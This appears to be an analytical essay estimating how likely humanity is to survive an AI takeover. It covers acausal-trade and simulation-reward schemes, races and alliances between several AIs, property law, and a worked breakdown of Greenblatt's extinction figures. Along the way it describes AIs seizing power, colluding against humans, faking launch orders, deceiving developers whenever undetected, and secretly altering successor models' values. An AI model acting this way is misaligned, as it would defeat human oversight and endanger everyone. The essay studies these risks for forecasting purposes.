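Matolcsi replied that many people don't think like total utilitarians when their children's lives are at stake. He plans to contribute part of his own share of the future if he ever has one. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the reachable universe, 80 people could provide one part in 100 million by giving up their entire shares, and a larger group could provide the same amount with each person giving up very little.

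But Matolcsi might not feel the same way in a million years, when the danger has passed and the planets have other uses. One commenter compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep such a vow if it applied to only a hundred-millionth of his money. Others warned him against binding himself at all, because an agent that makes firm acausal commitments might be open to blackmail. He eventually promised to support the scheme unless someone found a serious new argument against it.

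Benefactors also have to know what an AI would accept as payment. It might want paperclips, gold obelisks or something nobody has thought of. Matolcsi suggested that survivors could simulate the creation of many AIs and pay each one in whatever it wanted. If 1% of real takeovers produced an AI that wanted obelisks, about 1% of the simulated ones would too, so that AI would have the same reason to show mercy as any other.

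Soares at first thought this would fail because the simulators would spread their efforts over countless civilisations that had never existed. Matolcsi persuaded him otherwise in a private discussion. Simulators could, for instance, watch for real species in their own region that were about to build a dangerous AI. Soares then accepted that the share of aliens who would pay because of such an agreement was not vanishingly small. He still thought the scheme amounted to a sale to aliens, who might well buy on a whim rather than because of the agreement.

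### Whether the AI would accept the argument

Other simulators might reward different behaviour. A victorious AI could run simulations of its own and reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi thinks humans would usually outbid it, because people who want to save Earth would give several planets for one, and an AI that values all planets equally would not. Soares had asked in 2022 why simulators should care about humans at all, when they could just as well reward an AI for filling the universe with corkscrews. If the AI thinks there is a probability p′ of a simulator that gives a reward R′ for killing people, the condition becomes

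pR − p′R′ > (1 − p − p′)c

If the two kinds of simulator seem equally likely and equally generous, the left side is zero and the AI has no reason to spare anyone. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a species like humanity have an obvious interest in simulating this moment in history, whereas beings who love corkscrews do not. This comparison of motives seems right, but it is a guess about minds and worlds that nobody has observed.

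The AI might also be able to tell that its world was real. Soares thought that reality contains far more computing power than any simulation, and that a superintelligence could check for this, perhaps by solving problems that demand enormous amounts of computation. However, an AI in a simulation that ran such checks before committing itself would fail Matolcsi's test. The AI also couldn't know how much computing power any simulators had, or whether they were interfering with its thoughts.

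Soares had a separate objection about an AI that cared only about its own experiences. He thinks that creating many copies of it and giving the disobedient ones a worse life would be a threat, and that sensible agents ignore threats so that others have no reason to make them. Matolcsi said he wanted even a disobedient AI to be glad it existed, so he was offering a reward, not making a threat.

The plan could fail simply because the AI doesn't take it seriously. Plenty of people who are shrewd about politics would never give up anything valuable because of an argument about simulations, and Matolcsi admits that an AI could be the same. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that acausal reasoning may be the best way to maximise expected value by certain standards, but that agents who use it don't necessarily acquire more resources. Training and competition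 might therefore produce AIs that ignore benefactors they can never meet.

Timing makes this worse. Another commenter pointed out that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when it may still be bad at predicting what distant civilisations will do. If those civilisations know that the AI's early decisions don't depend on what they will do, they have no reason to pay for them.

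### Living people or only copies

How many people survive, and in what form, depends on what the benefactors pay for. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving everyone alone and reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people it killed. He would still give two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their uploads in a good virtual world. He would cap the payment for uploads at two planets because he wants people to survive physically.

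A higher payment for living people works only if the difference is large enough. An AI that is choosing between a living Earth and uploads will choose the living Earth if

p × (R_living − R_uploads) > (1 − p) × (c_living − c_uploads)

Suppose keeping people alive costs the AI a billionth of its resources, uploading them costs a trillionth, and the AI thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of being rewarded for either. Keeping people alive is then the better choice only if its reward exceeds the reward for uploading them by about a millionth of the AI's resources. If the benefactors pay the same for both, the AI will upload everyone and use the Earth for something else.

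| Arrangement | What the AI would probably preserve |
|---|---|
| Later sale to aliens | Stored scans, unless it expects a much higher price for living people |
| Acausal trade or evidential cooperation | Whatever the distant partners care about, which could be living people |
| Rewards from simulators | Living people if the extra reward is large enough, otherwise uploads |
| Benefactors recreate people themselves | Nothing, since the only survivors are copies somewhere else |

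Lastly, Soares thought friendly civilisations elsewhere might simulate lost civilisations instead of paying the AIs that had destroyed them. This would avoid the difficulties of trading with the AIs, but everyone on Earth would still die.

These rewards would do little to protect people while the AI was seizing power. Matolcsi thinks an AI that expected a reward would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if that brought it closer to ruling the world. A reward of a millionth of its resources is worth far less to it than even a 1% better chance of getting all of them. He therefore agrees with Christiano that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and claims only that his argument is a strong reason not to put the chance of everyone dying above 80%.

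## Several AIs in power and the chance that one pays to preserve humans

A takeover could leave several AIs in power instead of one, which researchers call a multipolar takeover. The AIs would have different aims and would share the world's resources or fight over them. If one of them cared slightly about people, it could give the others resources in exchange for leaving people alive. Greenblatt makes a similar point about distant civilisations in his essay for Redwood Research. Nearly all of them might have better uses for their resources, but a tiny fraction could still offer enough to save humanity. By the same reasoning, several AIs look safer than one because only one of them has to care, although having more AIs also makes it more likely that one ruins the Earth.

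### The chance that at least one AI cares

Suppose there are n AIs, and each has an independent probability q of caring enough to pay. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If five AIs each have an independent 20% chance of caring about preserving humans, the chance that at least one cares is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Copies of the same AI don't count as separate minds. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. With ten independent minds, the chance that at least one would use resources to preserve humans would rise to 89%.

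The AIs' attitudes toward people would probably not be independent, though. AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so whatever made one AI indifferent to people could easily make the others indifferent too. Kokotajlo has suggested that rival groups of AIs might never form, because all the AIs could be copies of one model or trained very similarly.

A simple way to allow for this is to let s be the probability that similar training gives all the AIs the same attitude to people. If it doesn't, their attitudes are independent. The chance that at least one cares is then

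s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

| Probability that all five AIs share one attitude | Chance that at least one cares, if q is 20% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 100% | 20% |

More AIs also make it more likely that one wants people dead. If each of five independent AIs had a 5% chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile AI would be 23%. Such an AI might refuse any deal the caring AI could offer.

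### What the paying AI would need

Every AI that could make the Earth uninhabitable would have to agree not to. If none of them is in a hurry, an AI that wants to preserve humans should easily be able to compensate the others for agreeing. If it held 10% of all resources and devoted a millionth of its share to people, it could offer the others 10⁻⁷ of the total. Keeping the Earth habitable probably takes less than 10⁻⁹ of the total, so the offer is at least 100 times what the others would lose.

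The deal could still fail if each AI held out for more. Suppose one of ten equally powerful AIs offers to pay the other nine. Each of the nine knows that the deal needs its consent, so it demands a fifth of the budget, and together the demands add up to 180% of it. The paying AI could avoid this by offering each a small fixed sum, on condition that all nine accept. But this would work only if the others believed that it would let people die if one of them refused.

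They might also threaten people to get more. In his March 2026 essay *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, Richard Ngo argues that whoever controls the worst possible outcome can influence every ordinary decision. For example, a tyrant who occasionally executes people for disloyalty can make everyone else inform on their neighbours. An AI known to care about humans would be open to this kind of pressure, since any rival could threaten to overheat the Earth.

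The deal would also have to last, because a rival might take the payment and then fill the Earth with factories anyway. Paying in yearly instalments would help, but only while the remaining instalments were worth more to the rival than breaking the agreement.

An AI that cared slightly about people could save a few of them even if the other AIs didn't agree to protect the Earth, as long as they left its shelters alone. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. An AI that controlled a tenth of this and used a millionth of its share to support people could give them 2 megawatts, enough to grow food indoors for about 200 people at 10 kilowatts each. If AI industry grew to 1,000 times humanity's present energy use, which would warm the Earth by about 11°C, the same fractions would feed 200,000 people. Feeding 8 billion would require energy use to reach 40 million times the present level, and the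 Earth would be uninhabitable long before that. So such an AI might well prevent extinction by itself, but it would need the others' cooperation to save most people.

### Races and war between AIs

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs at war might have to build industry as fast as possible or seize resources that people need. Growing a couple of days faster can give one AI a much larger share of resources, even though it hardly changes the total that the AIs can eventually have.

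A hypothetical race between two equal AIs shows how large the difference can be. Their industries double every month, and each AI will get a share of the universe proportional to the size of its industry. To spare people, an AI must delay its growth by a month, and people survive only if both AIs wait.

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI waits** | Half each, and people survive | The AI gets a third, and people die |
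| **The AI rushes** | The AI gets two-thirds, and people die | Half each, and people die |

If both AIs wait, they lose only about one 60-billionth of what they could have had, because a few galaxies move out of reach. But each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. An AI would wait for a rival that was also waiting only if it valued human survival at more than a sixth of the universe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here an AI that cares slightly about people is worse off after a race because the people die, though an indifferent AI loses nothing.

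A payment of 10⁻⁷ of all resources is far too small to compensate a rival for slowing down in a race. Suppose slowing down would lose the rival 1% of what it expects to get. An AI whose industry doubled only once a year would lose that much by falling about 11 days behind an equal competitor. If the rival expects to get 10% of all resources, its loss is 10⁻³ of the total, or 10,000 times the payment. The caring AI would have to give up 1% of everything it had to compensate this one rival.

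An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, because no AI would fall behind if they all slowed down together. The AI that cares about humans would then have to compensate the others only for the tiny loss they all shared.

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes the same danger, a massive industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate, in which each would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by sparing people. This is only one reason for his 20% chance that a small motive would fail, so he must think it fairly unlikely. Christiano seems to worry about it more, though he was comparing causes of death and did not give this one a probability.

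Several AIs are therefore safer than one only if they are likely enough to make and keep a deal. The next table gives the probability of a successful deal at which five independent AIs are exactly as safe as one. It assumes that a single AI that cares about people always spares them, and that people die if the deal fails.

| Chance that any one AI cares | Chance that at least one of five cares | Chance of a successful deal needed to match a single AI |
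|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 22% |
| 20% | 67% | 30% |
| 50% | 97% | 52% |
| 85% | Over 99.9% | 85% |

Someone who thinks AIs will almost certainly be indifferent to humans should therefore prefer several of them, even if deals between them often fail. If Greenblatt's figure of 85% is right, more AIs would barely raise the chance that at least one cares, and they would add the danger of a race. Similar training weakens the case for several AIs. If q is 20% and the AIs have an 80% chance of sharing one attitude, a deal would have to succeed more than 68% of the time for several AIs to be better than one.

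Wars between AIs might not be very destructive. Kokotajlo has speculated, without much confidence, that they could consist mostly of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking, and might not destroy any property at all. He suggested that an AI that saw it was going to lose might surrender at once and keep a small share of power. Such a war would spare people from the fighting, but not from the industry that the AIs built in case they had to fight.

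The danger also depends on whether several AIs would be in power for long. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for a race. Kokotajlo thought in 2023 that several competing groups were plausible but no more than 80% likely, and he could easily imagine a single AI in control.

### Whether AIs would cooperate, and with whom

Many researchers expect very capable AIs to avoid wasteful races. One commenter on LessWrong thought it would be stupid for superintelligences to destroy resources they all wanted, and would be moderately surprised if they never learned to stop. Greenblatt was also fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans. The AIs might inspect each other's code to check that promises were sincere, or jointly build a new AI to enforce an agreement.

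It is unclear how soon they could do this. Today's models consist of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so an AI might have a complete copy of its rival and still not know whether to trust it. An AI that planned to deceive humans would also give its partners a reason to doubt its word. They might get round this by making sure each could still punish the others after the takeover. But cooperation would help people only if it began before the AIs made Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans.

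AIs that could cooperate this well might also cooperate against humans. Yudkowsky has argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals would probably make agreements among themselves and leave humanity out, because humans could not understand the AIs' minds well enough to take part. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares the situation to three criminals questioned separately by police. Two of them know each other well enough to guess each other's alibi. The third tells a different story and looks like the liar, although the other two had nothing against him.

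In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Kokotajlo pointed out that the colonial powers took control of other peoples even though they constantly fought each other. He expected competing AIs to disempower humans in the same way. To the AIs, this might be a complicated struggle that ended in a negotiated peace, but to humans it would be as if a single AI had taken over.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that AIs would naturally form such an alliance. When Kokotajlo compared humans to horses, which are very bad at coordinating, Hanson replied that horses had not built humans or brought them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse. AIs, by contrast, will start out working for different people and companies, often in competition with each other.

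Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an imaginary island that European explorers find in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, so the Europeans can only come as traders, servants and employees. The Atlanteans buy European technology, but their religion forbids them to learn how it works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though every European had arrived on their terms.

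His examples are better evidence that people would lose power than that they would all die. Colonial rule and the diseases that came with it killed enormous numbers of people, but most colonised peoples survived, partly because the colonisers wanted their labour. AIs with enough robots would not need human labour.

In 1763 the British government gave Native Americans a kind of protection that a caring AI might offer humans. It forbade its American colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, partly to avoid expensive wars with Native Americans. Many settlers ignored the order, and Britain lost the power to enforce it when the colonies became independent. An AI that cares a little about people may likewise fail to protect them if those who want their land are numerous and hard to control.

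An alliance of AIs against humanity would not necessarily end in extinction, because taking power and deciding what to do with the Earth are separate decisions. An AI that cared slightly about people could help the others seize power, then accept a very slightly smaller share of the universe in return for the Earth. Good coordination between AIs could therefore make a takeover both more likely and less deadly.

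### Whether property law would protect people

Hanson and the researcher Matthew Barnett hope that AIs would keep obeying laws that also protect humans. Barnett thinks AIs could become far richer than people by selling their work honestly, so they would have no need to rob or kill anyone. He compares them to Jeff Bezos, who has no reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker. People would no longer earn much from work, but they could live on investments and pensions, as many retired people do now.

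Barnett also thinks AIs would want to protect property out of self-interest. If a government took all the wealth of everyone over 80, younger people would worry that they might be next. An AI that helped rob humans would set a similar precedent, and it might be robbed itself once newer AIs had made it obsolete.

This is mainly an argument that a violent takeover is unlikely. But it also applies after a takeover, because several AIs that shared power would need some way to settle who owned what.

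The precedent should frighten AIs only if they think it could apply to them. European governments protected their own citizens' property for centuries while taking land from the peoples they colonised, and few Europeans concluded that their own property was in danger. AIs could similarly make laws that protected AIs and excluded humans. Barnett's point about obsolete AIs is a good reason for AIs to protect older ones, but they could do that without protecting people.

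Ngo's essay suggests another weakness. He argues that property rights depend on a commitment to punish theft even when the punishment costs far more than the theft did. Britain's defence of the Falkland Islands, for instance, made little sense in terms of costs and benefits, but a country that defends its territory anyway gives its enemies less reason to attack. He lists several economic ideas about AI that he distrusts, including paying AIs to cooperate and owning galaxies, but leaves most of the criticism to his readers.

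His argument extends easily to human property. Suppose an AI seizes land from humans that is worth a billionth of all resources, and the other AIs would lose a thousandth by punishing it. If they decide each case separately, they will let it keep the land, and soon no human land will be safe. They could prevent this by committing in advance to punish every theft. AIs would have good reason to do this for their own property, but it is less clear that they would risk a war over someone else's.

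People could lose their land legally. Ngo objects to taxes on the value of land because they put pressure on uses that earn little money, such as community centres. For example, a field might produce goods worth 3 when a human farms it and 100 when it holds machines. A tax of 5% of what the land could earn would be 5, which is more than the farmer produces, so she would have to pay from her savings or sell the field.

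Ngo admits that people who rely on economics have made some very good predictions about AI, including how widely people would use it and how much they would invest in it. He suggests that economic reasoning may work best over short periods, while institutions are stable, and less well once AIs can hold political power. If so, past success at predicting investment is a poor reason to trust the same methods to predict what would happen to human property after a takeover.

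### Whether protection would last

Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, thinks that even a peaceful world of many AIs would probably be fatal to humans. His October 2025 essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes, far too optimistically in his view, that AI improves gradually, the AIs are fairly kind, defensive technology works well, and the AIs respect property and treat the Earth as a protected zone. It also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority is in charge.

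Arnold expects digital minds to evolve toward greed. They are easy to copy and modify, so at least one line of them would want to take as much as it can. Its descendants would also be greedy, and they would own more and more of the solar system. Everyone could be generous while there were plenty of unused resources, but once those ran out, the Earth would be valuable and its owners would be very slow and weak. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years after this kind of AI development, and he thinks 80 is very unrealistic.

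He gives an example from Factorio, a computer game in which a stranded engineer builds factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures, and spent a long time looking for an oil field that wasn't in the middle of one of their colonies. But when they kept attacking his mines, he noticed how convenient it would be to destroy a small settlement, and even began to think it would be merciful. He accepts that a game proves little, and adds real cases such as the American seizure of native land.

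Arnold gives no calculation for his range of dates, but if the greedy AIs began with a millionth of all resources, they would have to grow by about 19% a year relative to the rest to catch up in 80 years. To catch up in 10 years, they would have to quadruple relative to the rest every year. Both are possible if industry is doubling every year or faster, but the other AIs could notice and try to stop them.

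Competition would do much less to eliminate slight care for people. An AI that gave up a millionth of its resources every time its industry doubled would be only 0.1% smaller after 1,000 doublings than one that gave up nothing. The greedy AIs in Arnold's argument win because they expand into places that others leave alone, so caring slightly about people would hardly put an AI at a disadvantage unless people were in the way.

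Arnold agrees that superintelligences could probably prevent all this by making a permanent agreement. But he thinks they would have to do it very early, because for minds that think so fast, a year might equal hundreds or thousands of years of human history. If they waited, the most powerful AIs might no longer care about anything the first ones wanted to protect.

One reader pointed out that the greedy AIs might not be able to conquer a well-defended Earth, or might not think it worth the trouble. Humans would then lose the rest of the universe but would not die out. This objection is serious because Arnold's argument depends on the attackers winning, not just owning more. Besides killing, his forecast covers people who die out gradually, become uploads without clearly consenting, or have to change themselves so much to keep up that they stop being human. Greenblatt would count some of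 these outcomes as extinction only if people had not freely chosen them, and nearly all of them would come too late to count in Christiano's ten-year estimate.

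## Combining the parts into a probability of extinction

Greenblatt's 2025 essay for Redwood Research gives a separate probability for each of the main ways a takeover could kill people. He combined them into a 25% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of about 50% of people. He called the essay "pretty low-effort notes", and most of its inputs are guesses. But because he wrote them down, readers can repeat the calculation and see which guesses matter most.

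### Greenblatt's calculation

Every number here is conditional on a takeover. Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion:

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them or because it expects a reward.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of impatience, a race between AIs, or neglect. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which he rounds to 70%.
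3. He gives a 30% chance that the motive is strong, meaning that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on human survival. A strong motive would probably overcome these obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. The result is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, which leaves a 28% chance that a large share of people die.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He allows for this by lowering the 28% to about 25%.
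5. He thinks everyone dies in 15 of those 25 percentage points.

The last two steps are judgements rather than calculations. However, 15% is also his chance that the AI has no motive to spare people, and he expects everyone to die in that case. The other 10 points would then be takeovers in which the AI has some motive to spare people, but not enough to save everyone. For example, it might save some people in shelters and let the rest die.

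Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill about 30% of people on average. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points of that. Takeovers in which most people die but some survive contribute another 7, and those in which a smaller share die contribute about 7 more.

He then adds an 8% chance that a hostile AI kills many people, including a 4% chance that it kills everyone. Finally, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the seizure of power to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

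If the three causes are independent, humanity survives only by escaping all of them, so the probability of extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.22

Even if no two of the causes ever occurred together, the total would be only about 23%. Greenblatt's 25% is therefore rounded up slightly.

For the expected fatality share, he assumes that about 35% of people die in takeovers that do not end in extinction:

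0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but his other numbers support it. They imply that if humanity survives, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the seizure of power 21% and hostility 3%. Together these would kill 36% of people (1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97).

In a later comment on the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and gave a 25% chance of something "effectively like extinction". If the 25% also covers only industrial expansion, it replaces his earlier 15%, and the total chance of extinction rises to about 32%. If it covers every cause, his total has hardly changed.

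### Why the ratio of extinction to mass death must change

In Greenblatt's estimate, 60% of the takeovers in which industry kills a large share of people end in extinction (15 out of 25). This ratio would be wrong for an AI that is much less likely to care about people.

One reader of the essay gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare people. The reader put about 1% on the AI learning to care about people in training, 1% on trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% on trade with aliens. The figure for aliens is low because they would have to mind the loss of humanity in particular, and not accept a trillion happy beings somewhere else as a substitute.

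Suppose the AI has a 12.5% chance of having a motive to save people, the middle of the reader's range, and that such a motive fails 15% of the time. Industry then kills a large share of people in 1 − 0.125 × 0.85 = 89% of takeovers. Nearly all of that 89% should be extinction, because the AI has no motive to save anyone in 87.5% of takeovers, and Greenblatt expects an AI like that to kill everyone. Applying the old ratio would instead give a 54% chance of extinction, with many survivors in the other 35%.

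A simple model avoids this mistake. If m is the chance that the AI has some motive to spare people, everyone dies when it has none, and some people survive industrial expansion when it has one, then

P(extinction given takeover) = 1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95 = 1 − 0.912m

With Greenblatt's m of 0.85, this gives 22%. The model leaves out AIs that never expand, so its results may be a few points too high, especially when m is small.

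### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one part of Greenblatt's estimate at a time and keeps the rest the same. For expected deaths, it uses his implied averages for industrial expansion, in which 70% of people die when a motive is not enough and 9% die when it is.

| Change | Extinction given takeover | Expected fatality share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 51% |
| The AI has a 50% chance of caring and expects no reward | 54% | 71% |
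| The chance of a motive is 10–15%, as the reader thinks | 86–91% | 91–94% |
| The chance of a motive is 1% | 99% | 99% |
| A race makes the motive fail half the time, but some people always survive | 22% | 64% |
| A race makes the motive fail half the time, and half of the failures kill everyone | 42% | 69% |
| The seizure of power kills 50% on average, with a 20% chance of extinction | 35% | 68% |
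| The seizure of power still kills 25% on average, but usually kills almost nobody or everyone | 36% | 51% |
| Hostility is twice as likely | 26% | 55% |

The chance of a motive matters far more than anything else. The 1% row is close to Soares's original position, though he has not given this number.

Greenblatt's optimism also depends heavily on the AI hoping for rewards from aliens, distant civilisations or simulators. He guessed that such rewards provided about 60% of his confidence that the AI would have a motive to spare people, and the AI's own care for them about 40%. Someone who rejects the arguments about rewards but accepts the rest of his estimate would put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 54%, based on his roughly 50% chance that the AI's own care would motivate it. In another reply he put that chance at 35%, which would raise the chance of extinction to 68%.

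In the same reply, Greenblatt gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the AI's own care and this incentive were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 84%, almost his original figure. But those conditions might not hold, and Greenblatt agreed that the AI's care and the incentive are correlated. He would expect less kindness from both AIs and trading partners if humans, after thinking it over, would not bother to rescue other humans. If the AI cared only in cases where trade would have protected people anyway, the combined chance would be 75%, and the probability of extinction would rise to 32%.

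Raymond Arnold gave lower figures in the same discussion. He thought the chance should be no higher than 50% that trade would save people from something like death, and no higher than about 25% that niceness would. If these are independent, the chance of a motive is at most 62.5% and the chance of extinction is at least 43%. He said he would personally go much lower on niceness, and that only doubt about his own reasoning kept his figure for trade above 1%, so his own view is probably close to that of the reader who gave 10–15%.

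The effect of a race is less certain, because an AI that cared slightly might or might not be able to keep a few people alive in shelters. Greenblatt did not estimate how often anyone would survive a race, so the two rows in the table are only examples.

The estimate for the seizure of power could also be wrong in either direction. One reader thought an AI might trigger a nuclear war as the fastest route to power, perhaps by faking human orders to launch. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that a gloomier view of nuclear winter was probably out of date. Greenblatt had also been partly persuaded by the fact that most human coups kill few people. Other readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and AIs do not. This is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't show that killing people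 would help an AI take power.

The chance of extinction would also be higher if Levin is right that few takeovers would kill an intermediate share of people. In his estimate, the worst group accounts for nearly nine-tenths of expected deaths. If that also held for deaths during the seizure of power, Greenblatt's average of 25% would come mostly from a chance of extinction of about 22%, with only a few points from killing part of the population. The total chance of extinction would rise from 22% to 36%, while the expected fatality share would stay at 51%.

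### Multiplying by the probability of takeover

In an August 2026 interview with Patel, Greenblatt put the chance of AI takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%". Multiplying this by his 25% chance of extinction given takeover yields a 9–10% chance of extinction caused by a takeover by 2040, though the deaths could follow up to 300 years later. This figure excludes later takeovers and extinction from other causes. He made the two estimates about a year apart and may not have used exactly the same definition of takeover.

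Other combinations give very different results:

| Probability of takeover | Extinction in 25% of takeovers | Extinction in 42% of takeovers | Extinction in 90% of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 5.5% | 9% | 20% |
| 37.5% | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 21% | 45% |

The 22% is Christiano's total from 2023, and the 50% is close to his 2026 figure for the fastest development. The 42% comes from the more deadly race in the previous table, and the 90% is roughly the result for an AI with a 10–15% chance of a motive. The top row's results are probably too high because Christiano's 2023 definition of takeover is broader than Greenblatt's.

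The largest result is about eight times the smallest. The estimates of takeover differ by a factor of 2.3 (50 ÷ 22), and the estimates of what happens afterwards differ by a factor of 3.6 (90 ÷ 25). Among people who already consider takeover a serious possibility, disagreement about what follows can therefore matter more than disagreement about takeover itself. The reverse is true if the comparison includes sceptics, because takeover estimates of 2% and 50% differ by a factor of 25. A forecaster who gives takeover a 2% chance will put extinction by this route at 2% at most, however deadly a takeover would be.

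An older estimate, *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), compared superhuman AI with sets of past events that might resemble it. The expected degree of AI control over the world came out much higher than the probability of human extinction, which gives some support for estimating the two separately. But Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and non-academic, and the result depends on which events are similar enough to count.

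Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when the first probability already includes killing. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population. He would put it at 50% if companies took only the safety measures that normal business incentives encourage. Multiplying his 20% by Greenblatt's 25% would give 5%, but this would count the possibility of mercy twice, because the 20% already excludes AIs that would spare people. The 20% is much closer to an estimate of extinction than of takeover, though it may be slightly too broad even for that, since one of his supporting arguments is that AIs would want to "eliminate or disempower" humans.

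Another 2026 forecast, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, multiplies a longer chain of steps. One of the claims its author considers is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would spare humanity, which the author says never seemed plausible. The result of the multiplication is 42.22%. The author then gives 60% weight to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, whose median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 0.88%:

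0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The author admits that the weight is largely arbitrary and that averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities was also possible. With the same weights, that would give about 4%. Also, the superforecasters were estimating the probability of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, which is not the same as doom. The forecast's two decimal places therefore don't indicate how reliable it is.

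### How takeover and lack of care are connected

The probabilities can be multiplied even if takeover and care are not independent, as long as the estimate of care is for AIs that take over. Those AIs may care less about people than AIs in general do.

An invented example shows the difference. In half of all futures, training goes badly. AIs take over in 60% of these futures, and 60% of the AIs in them have some motive to spare people. In the other half, training goes better. AIs take over in 15% of those futures, and 95% of the AIs have such a motive. The overall chance of takeover is 37.5%. Across all futures, 77.5% of AIs have such a motive, but only 67% of those that take over do, because four-fifths of takeovers happen where training went badly. Using 77.5% in the model gives a 29% chance of extinction given takeover, while using the correct figure of 67% gives 39%.

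Greenblatt's 85% is already conditional on takeover, so lowering it again because of the takeover would count the same evidence twice. The dispute is over how much a takeover should lower the estimate. Compared with Greenblatt, the reader who gave 10–15% treats a takeover as much stronger evidence that the AI doesn't care about humans. The reader guessed that if some of the developers' aims did get into the AI, they would be distorted 99% of the time, so that the AI might fill the world with crude simulated humans praising its work.

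Another reader argued that if training easily gave AIs a little care for people, alignment should be fairly easy, because developers would only have to amplify that care. A forecaster who gives a high chance of care should then give a lower chance of takeover. This seems partly right, but an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on people would have to care a million times more to spend a thousandth. Even then, it might want power for itself.

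An AI might also refuse to seize power for reasons unrelated to how much it cares about people. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety will depend largely on AIs rejecting opportunities to go rogue, and much less on their wanting the same long-term future as humans. A model could lose its objection to seizing power but keep some concern for people, so a takeover would be only weak evidence that it didn't care about them. But a model could also behave safely for years without caring about people at all, and then nothing would protect them if its objection failed once.

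The cause of the takeover therefore matters. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt described AIs that take over because they want a high score on their tasks. Developers punish cheating when they notice it but accidentally reward it otherwise, so the AIs learn to deceive people whenever they can get away with it. This might not remove any concern the AIs already had for people. In another version, AIs running a company's research secretly give the next model different values because this helps them complete their own task. The AI that took power would then have values chosen for a purpose unrelated to people, so there would be less reason to expect it to care about them. Greenblatt thought a takeover would probably happen for some odd reason that neither he nor Patel had mentioned, so it is hard to say which version is more representative.

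A trait can also pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it. Greenblatt told Patel about a case at Google DeepMind, where models kept lamenting their own failures. As he remembered it, researchers removed every example of this behaviour from the data that gave a new model its initial habits, but the new model still became "depressed". A little care for people, or indifference to them, could persist in the same way. If a family of models shared either trait, nearly every takeover by those models might have the same outcome for people.

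The link between takeover and care also affects how much safety work reduces the probability of extinction. Suppose that, in the invented example, better safeguards prevented every takeover in the futures where training went well, but no others. The probability of takeover would fall by a fifth, from 37.5% to 30%. But the AIs in the prevented takeovers would have been the most likely to spare people, so the probability of extinction would fall by only about 7%, from 14.6% to 13.6%.

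## What is lost when takeover and extinction share one number

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about extinction and permanent loss of power in a single question, so the answers can't show how likely respondents think it is that people will die. News reports and public warnings also often fail to distinguish the two. How much this matters depends on what people use the number for.

### One question for two outcomes

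AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its main question about disaster, it asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who gives extinction a 9% chance and severe disempowerment a 1% chance should answer 10%, as should one who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9%.

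An answer of 10% therefore gives only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. It also isn't an estimate of the probability of AI takeover, because a takeover that left people rich and healthy might not count as "similarly" severe, and permanent rule by a dictator who used AI might count as disempowerment even though no AI had taken power.

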